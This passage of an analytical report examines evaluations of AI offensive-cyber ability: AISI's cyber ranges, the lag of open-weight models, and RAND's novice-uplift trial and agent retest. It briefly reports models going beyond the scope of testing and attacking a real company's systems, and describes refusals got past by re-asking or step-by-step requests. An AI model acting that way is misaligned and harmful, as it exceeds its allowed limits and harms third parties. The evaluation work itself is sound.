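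The token limit kept the suite useful for longer by making models fail more often, and it kept newer results comparable with older ones. But it also made the models look weaker than they were. AISI later calculated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No task in the suite is that long, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. For models of the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore partly reflects how AISI set up the test, and it probably understates how fast the best models were improving.

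All of these horizons come from isolated tasks. AISI excluded the ranges because it had only two, so a 14-hour horizon is no evidence that a model could carry out a 14-hour intrusion. The Last Ones range is better evidence of whether models can carry out long intrusions. The strongest models completed about 20 hours' worth of expert work on it, but in well under 80% of attempts.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

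The models that set these records are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. The developer can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a private copy, which the developer can't recall. Users can often remove the safeguards it was trained with. The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before an ability is available to everyone.

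In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model at the time. It did about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

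DeepSeek V4-Pro's results were more uneven. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on narrow tasks, but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models even at release. Judging V4-Pro by its CTF scores would have overstated its ability to carry out a whole attack. AISI gives the ranges less weight in estimating the gap because it has so few of them. It adds that a model could stall because it cannot do one particular step or because it has difficulty keeping a long plan going. The wider gap on the ranges is still more relevant to what an attacker could achieve.

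GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro did have an advantage on price. At the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts greatly help a model that succeeds occasionally, but not one that can never get past a certain step. V4-Pro's safeguards led it to refuse a few tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

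Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI tested it jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI, which published the preliminary results (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

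How far behind Kimi K3 was depends on the comparison. Its average on The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so by that measure it was about five months behind. Its one completed attack came just over three months after Mythos Preview's first. But the joint test also included ExploitBench, in which models try to turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into a working exploit. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any program on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. On this evidence, open-weight models were catching up faster at finding their way through a weak network than at making difficult exploits.

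By then, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the best two had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The range was becoming too easy for measuring differences between the leading models.

### What the two ranges leave out

AISI cautiously concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once somebody had directed it to do so and given it access. The results support this conclusion, but only with all of those conditions.

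The least serious omission is probably the break-in. The ranges start with the agent already able to reach the network, so they don't test, for example, whether a model can trick an employee into giving up a password. Ghanem defended this choice by saying that attackers have many ways to get initial access and that the institute wanted to learn what a model could do afterwards. That is reasonable, as long as nobody treats a completed range as a complete intrusion from outside, because someone who couldn't get into a network before would still need a way in.

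The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. Nobody was watching the network in either range, and neither had the software that companies use to detect and block intruders. Ghanem had said that the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. The institute's early plans included monitoring, but the first two ranges went into use without it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends that evaluators add active defenders.

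The agents paid no penalty for noise, either. They could scan everything, guess passwords and retry failed exploits for as long as their tokens lasted. The sum that makes long attacks hard to complete also makes them hard to hide. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of raising an alarm, about 81% of complete attacks would raise at least one, and retries would push that figure higher. A success rate from an unwatched range may therefore fall a long way when somebody is watching. It is also possible that agents would behave more quietly if they had a reason to, and these tests cannot show whether they would. (Nor do agents always stay within the task. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in a July 2026 evaluation in which models went beyond the scope of testing.)

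The Last Ones has no defenders, so its results are weak evidence about what a model could do to a bank, where staff watch the network day and night. The range is fairly realistic for a business like the dental wholesaler, which has nobody watching. A model that finishes the attack in six tries out of ten is a serious threat to such a business if an attacker can use it.

CAISI also notes that The Last Ones, unlike real networks, contains an intentional attack path. Its designers planted a route to the database, so an agent that keeps searching will eventually find something useful, whereas a real network may have nothing to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute's later range, Zero Energy, has no planted route.

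## Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted way in

A planted route guarantees that a persistent attacker will find something. The designer also knew about every weakness along it in advance, and specialists have usually described those weaknesses in public, so a model may recognise them from its training data. A model that reaches the end has shown that it can explore, plan and use known techniques, but not that it can get through a network whose owners believe there is no way in.

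The earlier results are still useful despite this objection, because neglect has left many real companies with a route at least as easy. The objection matters more for organisations that take security seriously, such as a bank or a defence contractor. Their defence depends on an intruder looking everywhere and finding nothing usable, and a range with a planted route cannot test that.

Without a planted route, the testers no longer know that a solution exists. If every model fails, the models may be too weak, or the network may have no opening. The testers also can't mark out 32 steps along a path that nobody has planned.

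### Building the network

AISI built a series of harder ranges after April 2026, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy is the hardest of them so far, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

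The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the company with designing and building the ranges for the institute's first study of multi-step attacks, so it knew the earlier method well. The design process included threat modelling, in which designers work out who might attack a system and how, then plan defenses against each possibility. The NCSC helped review the resulting security architecture.

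*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the layout and some of the protections. The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing Windows logins centrally. The Carnegie Mellon and AgentCyberRange networks had no centrally managed Windows logins. Zero Energy has three separate Active Directory "forests", one for each of the corporate, management and research parts of the company. A forest is the outermost security boundary in Active Directory, so an attacker who controls one should not automatically control another. At the dental wholesaler, by contrast, one stray login led to everything else.

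Several of the protections guard against that kind of carelessness. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, so an intruder on an ordinary office computer should find no administrator's login there. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it hard for an intruder to read or alter messages between them. Staff use single sign-on instead of many separate passwords. The machines also run endpoint protection (software that detects and blocks malicious programs), which AISI's first two ranges lacked.

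The models began on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no login details for the network. Their goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the company. To prove success, a model had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password there, much like the hidden string in a CTF. AISI told the models only the objective.

### Twenty-three solved runs

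AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version of the model that OpenAI had not yet released.

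The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines reported those numbers, but the median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's staff spent five months building the test, so coverage that compared those months with the model's five hours was comparing two different tasks. A fair comparison would need human experts attacking the same network.

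Even the median cost is small compared with what an intruder might gain by stealing commercial research. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, so the model could solve a much harder network without exceeding the 100 million that AISI allowed on its first two ranges.

Two models solved Zero Energy at the first attempt, about seven months after Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Thesis9 adds that the institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that progress is slowing.

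The Astra results also clarify GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Two other models reached the goal, so there was a route that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, did not find. Without those successes, its failures could have meant that the network was secure. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A test that one model always fails and the next always passes shows that something changed between them, but gives little idea of how much. A stronger model cannot beat 12 out of 12, so the models that pass can be compared only on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in a little over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, at about 40% of the cost.

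### Research instead of recognition

According to AISI's technical report, as Zorz quotes it, the two Astra models investigated the protected services by forming hypotheses about how a service worked, designing experiments to test them, and combining what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired a broken one. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models behave this way in any of its earlier ranges.

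Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, got into the copy of Equifax's network through a famous flaw that it recognised at once. Zero Energy had no famous flaw for its designers to copy, and no published account of the network existed for a model to remember. The Astra models surely used a lot of general knowledge from their training, as any human expert would, but they had to work out for themselves how to apply it.

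The range may partly explain why this behavior seemed new. An attacker who knows the standard techniques has little reason to do original research in a network with a planted route, so a model capable of such research might never have shown it. The Last Ones could not have shown whether Mythos Preview could do this. AISI's observation is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can do original research, but weaker evidence that no earlier model could.

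AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, its top cyber risk level, since one criterion for that rating is carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

### What 12 out of 12 supports

A model with a perfect score over 12 runs may still fail sometimes. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra solves the range with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of 12 successes in a row is then *p*¹², which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.78. If the true success rate were below 78%, the chance of a perfect score would be less than 5%. This makes 78% the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate.

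GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, which gives a lower bound of about 76%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would reduce the bound to about 66%, but an infrastructure fault caused that interruption. The best score on The Last Ones as of July, 7 out of 10, has a lower bound of only about 39%. The Astra models were more reliable on this hard range than the summer's best models were on The Last Ones, which is easier.

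Reliability matters in practice because each failed attempt could alert the target. An attacker using a model that succeeds three times in ten has to expect several failures, while one attempt will usually be enough with a model that succeeds at least 78% of the time.

But the 78% applies only to this network and this set-up. AISI ran one network twelve times, which measures how consistently the model can do the same task, not how many hardened networks it could get through. If GPT-6.2 Astra could find an opening in only half of all such networks, twelve runs on a single network would give either 12 out of 12 or zero, depending on which half it came from. Twelve runs on twelve different networks would have been much better evidence about hardened networks in general, but at five months each, building them one after another would have taken AISI five years.

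### The error in the router

AISI intended the models to start outside the company's defenses, take over a machine exposed to the outside world, and work inward. Instead, a misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, directly from their starting machine. They still had no login details. AISI describes this position as "assumed compromise", the term security testers use when an exercise begins with the intruder already inside.

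The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the Astra models could have broken in from the internet. They cover what happens after a break-in, which The Last Ones also tested. The error may also have made the later stages easier, because the models could directly contact servers that an intruder would normally have to reach through other machines.

It also weakens the claim that the network had no easy way in. Nobody planted this opening, but it let the models get past the outer defenses easily. This is fairly realistic, because companies with sound security plans also misconfigure devices, and a review of the architecture won't necessarily catch the mistake. Still, anyone who cites Zero Energy as a test of a properly hardened network should add that its outer layer did not work.

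### Missing protections and missing people

AISI knew of two other weaknesses when it published. Windows has a set of protections that use virtualization to keep some login secrets in a sealed-off part of memory. AISI turned these off because they worked badly on the range, which ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines. Stealing logins is a large part of most intrusions, so turning the protections off could have made a real difference.

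The systems also lacked any software updates from September 2026 or later, so they were at least two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them. That gap matters more than it would in most years because it included October's surge in Microsoft security advisories, and Zero Energy's Windows machines had none of the resulting fixes. The models couldn't read those advisories during the test, but they could have discovered some of the same flaws themselves. A company that had installed every update might have been a noticeably harder target.

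The endpoint protection worked automatically, but no security team looked at its warnings, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to the intrusion. So the results don't show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done serious damage on a live network. Time matters here because a median run lasted more than 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days with GPT-6 Astra, and experiments on live services tend to leave traces. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable.

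Zero Energy was hardened like a large, careful company's network but monitored like a small company's, and few real targets combine the two. An organisation that keeps three separate login systems and a dedicated workstation for administrators usually also pays someone to monitor them. The result is most worrying for organisations that bought good defenses but don't monitor them.

### Smaller and tidier than a real company

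Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on the company's own premises. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security, and AISI acknowledges that a network without any is unusual. The test doesn't show whether the Astra models would do better or worse against a network that uses cloud services. They might do worse because a large specialist team maintains the cloud provider's login system, or better because links between cloud and office systems create more places for mistakes.

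The range had no real users or old equipment, which probably made it harder to attack than a real company in some respects. At a real company, an intruder can exploit employees who reuse passwords, store them in documents and open attachments they shouldn't, as well as old servers that stay connected because one department still needs them. However, the models in Zero Energy had a smaller network to search than they would have had at a large company, with fewer irrelevant machines to waste time on.

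The Astra models had no internet access throughout, a sensible precaution after an incident in July 2026 in which models under test attacked a real company's systems. This held them back, because an attacker's model could look up newly published flaws, read technical documentation and download tools. The Astra models had only what was on their starting machine and what they remembered or wrote themselves.

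### Safeguards off, and one developer

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and using filters to block its answers. Disabling them is the right way to measure a model's ability, because a refusal would hide it, but the success rates don't measure what a member of the public could do with the released product. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whose activity it monitors.

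Those safeguards protect against misuse only while OpenAI controls the model. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level of cyber ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC bases this on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months. The forecast is plausible but may be a little early for this kind of attack, since open-weight models have lagged further behind on ranges than on narrow tasks.

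All three models came from OpenAI, so the results don't show whether other developers' models could do the same. AISI expects to test some of those models on Zero Energy later. OpenAI probably won't keep this lead for long, judging by one earlier case in which GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones within weeks of Mythos Preview first doing so.

### A floor for what?

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes that the Astra models can probably do more. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

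This is right as a statement about ability. Whatever the test conditions, a model that devised an attack through a network like this one has shown that it can devise such attacks. Incalmo had already shown how much a good scaffold can improve a model's performance, and internet access, which the model lacked here, could help too.

Models could succeed less than 78% of the time against real hardened companies, because the router error, the missing Windows protections, the old updates and the lack of anyone to respond all made the test easier. Correcting any of these could lower the success rate, but nobody yet knows by how much.

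An earlier test of GPT-6 Astra gives reason for caution about the Zero Energy result. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. About two months later, the same model was reported to have solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, or if AISI gave the model more time. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, so a target that one tester calls hardened may be only moderately protected by another's standards.

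The NCSC took a similar view. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argued that progress in the leading models changes the risks for every organisation. The agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some proportion of UK company networks. It was most concerned about those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

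Its advice to technical staff begins at the edge of the network, where they should take systems off the internet if possible and update the rest within hours. KBY Technologies notes that none of this is new. The advice follows from the test result, even though the edge hardly mattered in the test. If strong internal defenses did not stop a model that was already inside, it becomes more important to keep intruders out and to notice the ones who get in.

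### Starting outside and starting inside

AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy. In one, the model will begin outside the network and have to break in. In the other, it will begin with a foothold, so that the test covers only what it does from there. The current version lacks the first condition and gave the model a head start like the second only by accident.

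The chance of completing an attack from outside is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal once inside. Almost all the evidence from the November runs concerns the second number. If that number is at least 78%, a model that gets in on half its attempts will complete between 39% and 50% of attacks from outside. A model that gets in on only one attempt in 20 will complete at most 5%, even if it always reaches the goal once inside.

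The two numbers also require different defenses. A model that nearly always succeeds from a foothold but rarely gets one is mostly a danger to organisations with exposed systems, or with an employee who lets an intruder in. A model that succeeds from both starting points would be a danger to almost anyone without a security team. Multiplying the two numbers gives only an approximate result, because a model that breaks in by itself might land on a less useful machine than the one testers provide, or might already have set off an alarm.

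## Does AI help novices attack? The RAND trial and its retest

AISI's ranges test a model working alone after professional testers have set it up. An unskilled attacker has to do much more with a chatbot, which only gives advice, than with an agent that runs commands itself. RAND, an American research organisation, tested both on the same set of attacks. It first tested 157 volunteers, half of whom had AI chatbots, and almost none of the volunteers finished the harder attacks. It then tested an agent without volunteers, and the agent finished all of the harder attacks.

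### Why uplift needs a control group

A model's own score doesn't show how much uplift it gives people. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks by itself. If novices solve 50% of them with a search engine and 52% with the model, the model adds almost nothing. If novices solve 5% without the model and 45% with it, the model helps them a great deal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring harmful uplift, therefore recommends that developers publish three scores: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

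The people without AI are the control group, and they need whatever a real novice would have, such as a search engine. Researchers also have to choose at random who gets the AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest on Hack The Box, a site with practice targets for hackers. The 120 AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the 958 human-only teams. But teams had registered as one kind or the other, and some of the gap could exist because teams that bring AI agents to a hacking contest may be keener or more skilled to begin with.

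It is hard to measure how much AI helps people, even with a randomised trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running them. Everyone in a trial's AI group should get the same treatment, but a developer may update the model or its safety filters halfway through. The control group should go without AI, which is hard to ensure when people use it for everyday work. People may also get better at using chatbots over time, so a result can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

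These studies are also fairly small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median sample of 110 people. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

### Two early attempts

AISI first studied the question before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, working with the security company Trail of Bits. The company's experts divided a cyberattack into small tasks and compared how well language models and experts performed each one. The AI Safety Institute (2024) concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks on which the models of the time could make a novice more capable or faster. It acknowledged that this conclusion rested on experts' judgement and that it had not measured what people could do without a model.

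In its early misuse research, the institute found that chatbots often provided much the same information as web searches, but could also coach users and help them when something went wrong. That extra help was a plausible source of uplift. But the models were often wrong, and a novice who can't spot a wrong answer may do worse with help than without it. Experts cannot tell by judgement alone which effect is larger.

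Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, using 62 volunteers from the company's staff. Half had experience in offensive security, and the rest were technical staff without it. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and an unmoderated version of Meta's Llama 3 405B. Each attack had four phases, from scanning the network to taking full control of the machine.

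The 31 novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%, or from about 1.0 to 1.3 phases each. None of them took full control of a machine in either hour. The *p*-value was 0.34, so if the model had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, which could also easily be due to chance.

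The order of the two hours makes even the 22% hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine each person attacked first, but the hour with the model always came second. The volunteers may have learned something in the first hour that helped them in the second, or they may have been short of time, since some sessions overran. One volunteer was reluctant to interrupt the chatbot's long answers because the observers might want to see them in full. If half the volunteers had started with the model, the effects of practice and fatigue would have roughly cancelled out.

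The study also shows why asking people whether AI helped them isn't enough. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but the novices' reports of its help had almost no correlation with how much faster they got through the phases.

### The trial of 2025–26

AISI later commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with a separate control group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers sorted them into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Only half the participants had access to AI.

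The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours for the challenges, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges included three complete attack chains, which the researchers divided into questions to see how far each person got.

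Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates of uplift for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. They treat the larger figure for novices as limited evidence of "skill-levelling", a pattern from other studies in which AI helps the least skilled people most.

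AI helped novices mostly on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to provide some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than a steady advantage at every stage. Early help can still raise the completion rate. If AI raises the share of novices who get past the first question from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of those who get past it finish the chain, completion rises from 10% to 15%. But if almost nobody can answer a later question, getting more people past the first one makes hardly any difference to completion, which would fit the results on the harder chains.

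Help getting started matters outside a trial because many would-be attackers presumably give up early. RAND advises developers to avoid enabling such new attackers, and advises companies to prepare for intruders who persist longer.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither speedup was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped some weak, slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true speedup for novices would be greater than 2.2 times.

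Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those, or one in five of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages. Meta's volunteers had used an unmoderated model, so the two studies measured slightly different things. RAND's figures are closer to the help a novice could get from a commercial chatbot than to the help the same models could have given without safeguards.

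### How small an effect could the trial detect?

A statistically insignificant result means chance could plausibly explain the difference between the groups. How much we can learn about the AI from such a result depends on the trial's power, the probability that it would detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false positive.

For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with that reliability is roughly

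2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the success rate without AI, *n* is the number of people in each group, and 2.8 comes from the two conventions above (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the power). With 157 people, each group has about 78. Suppose that 30% of the control group completes an attack, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.42, dividing by 78 gives 0.0054, and the square root of that is 0.073. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.21, or 21 percentage points. AI would have to raise the completion rate from 30% to about 51% before a trial of this size could be relied on to notice.

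Comparisons within a skill tier involve fewer people. If novices and technical participants each made up half of the sample, the figures would be:

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with AI and without | 78 | 21 points |
| Novices only, with AI and without | 39 | 29 points |
| Novices' uplift compared with technical participants' uplift | 39 in each of four groups | 41 points |

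The last row is the relevant one for skill-levelling. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, a gap of 13. Under these assumptions, the trial could reliably detect only a gap of at least 41 points, so it was unlikely to confirm that novices gain more, even if they do.

If AI raises novices' completion rate by 18 points, from 30% to 48%, the trial would find a significant effect less than 40% of the time with 39 novices in each group. An observed gain of 18 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 39 points, which includes both no help at all and a completion rate that more than doubles. Reliably detecting an 18-point gain would require a little over 100 novices in each group, and a 5-point gain would require more than 1,300.

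A gain of 5 percentage points could still be harmful. If 10,000 people tried an attack of that difficulty, 500 more would succeed. The trial's null result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots gave novices no help with the easiest chain. It is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a jump from 30% to 80%, which a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected.

The harder chains support a firmer conclusion, which is that chatbots of 2025 could not get most people through these attacks in the time they had. If none of 78 people with AI completed a chain, the true completion rate would very likely be below 4%. Aguirre and colleagues report that nearly all participants failed, so the limit is probably a little higher, but still low. A trial this small couldn't show whether AI had doubled a success rate of 1%, because that would be a difference of about one person.

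*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial from the same period, had a similar problem. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which is roughly four people against five in groups of about 76.

### Counting steps instead of completed attacks

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, measured how far 38 novices got through each task, which is one way to get more information from a small sample. "Script kiddie" is security slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools. The researchers built eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt and divided each into steps that experts had checked. The novices made 101 attempts, some with code from mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet.

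Novices with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. Unlike RAND's estimates for whole chains, this one is statistically significant. The group with code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. But a second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was inconclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen novice with code would do better than one without. A 50% chance would mean no effect. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few.

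These results are compatible with RAND's. A novice can get nearly a step further and still fail, so AI might help quite consistently while hardly changing completion rates. Progress is easier to measure than success but is a weaker indicator of danger, since someone who completes only three steps of a four-step attack hasn't stolen anything.

Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits the skill-levelling that Aguirre and colleagues suspected, but some of the gain could be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next with or without help.

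The same study gives a reason to doubt that refusals protect much. When the researchers asked ten models for help one step at a time, the models rarely refused, even though they identified the safety concerns in a separate check. Most produced functionally complete code. Each step looked harmless enough by itself, and a novice following a tutorial would naturally ask for one step at a time.

### The retest with an agent

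RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and RAND published the results on 28 May. By then the best models were much stronger than the ones participants had used, so RAND ran the same challenges again with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It published those results on 25 June.

The agent solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, and using the models cost under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only slightly, to get around frozen processes. The trial's participants had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours, even with a chatbot.

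The retest used newer models, let them run commands themselves, and involved no volunteers, so RAND's comparison can't separate the effects of these three changes. Incalmo and Naptime both showed that the same model can do far better in a different set-up, so some of the improvement may have been available in 2025 to anyone who gave the older models the right tools. Running Opus 4.1 or GPT-5 as an agent on the same challenges would help settle this, and would cost little at these prices.

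In at least one run, the researchers also saw a model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, so the run took less time and money than it would have on a fresh target. RAND reasonably treats this as a warning that an agent could take advantage of a half-repaired break-in. The head start hardly affects the main result, since the earlier model had evidently made progress without such help.

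### Could a novice have done it?

RAND infers from the retest that users without any security expertise can now solve all of these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. But no novices took part in the retest. The researchers instead typed prompts that a novice could have typed.

The inference is quite plausible. When a chatbot explains how to do something, a novice can misread the explanation, mistype a command or fail to understand the error message. An agent issues the command and reads the error message itself, so the person mostly has to state the goal and wait. If the researchers really put no expertise into the prompts, the same prompts probably wouldn't work much worse for someone else.

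But experts may contribute more than they put into the prompt. They know the challenge has a solution, so they don't give up when the first ten minutes produce nothing. They can also tell a frozen process from a slow one and recognize when the attack has worked. A novice could fail at any of these points, and the trial had already found that motivation may account for some of AI's early help. RAND acknowledges that installing and running the agent would put some people off, but expects that barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it.

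Research on biology suggests that novices using an AI model sometimes do worse than the model would alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models working alone were often more accurate still. However, these novices were consulting models, so they had more opportunities to make the result worse than someone who hands the whole job to an agent.

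A direct test would be easy because it would need few people. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 90% succeed with an agent, ten people per group would nearly always be enough to show a difference. If 30 novices tried Claude Code and all 30 succeeded, the true success rate would very likely be above 90%. Small samples were a problem for the first trial because its effects were modest.

At least one beginner seems to have done something similar outside the laboratory. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports breaches at 14 companies. One case shows that this can happen, but we don't know from it how many beginners tried and failed.

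RAND's inference is probably right for these challenges and for most people who are comfortable installing software. Its broader conclusion, that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", requires a further inference. The challenges, like AISI's first two ranges, had no defenders and always contained something to find. A novice attacking real companies has to choose a target that may have no usable flaw, and the attack may set off an alarm.

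Safeguards could stop some novices too. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that they won't work in the long run, because smaller open models are just as good as the leading ones and people will share them without guardrails. "Just as good" is an overstatement, since AISI measured a lag of four to seven months. But that lag offers little protection, because the model that solved RAND's challenges dates from early 2026 and open models could match it within months of its release.

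### Uplift when the agent does the work

When a person carries out an attack with advice from a chatbot, uplift is a natural measure of the chatbot's effect. An agent carries out most of the attack itself, so a novice's chance of success is roughly the chance of getting the agent working on the right target multiplied by the agent's own chance of succeeding. If a novice gets the agent working on the right target 60% of the time and the agent then succeeds 95% of the time, the novice completes 57% of attacks. A perfect agent would raise that only to 60%, but an agent that was easier to install or less likely to refuse could raise it much more.

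The model's solo score is therefore a better guide than it used to be, at least for attacks that a novice could not attempt without AI. If the success rate without AI is close to zero, uplift is close to the success rate with AI, and the agent's solo score is an approximate upper limit. Human trials are still the only way to measure the first part of the product. They could focus on what people still have to do, such as getting past refusals and recognising when the agent has gone wrong. RAND similarly recommends measuring the bottlenecks where a little extra help would quickly lead to more successful attacks.

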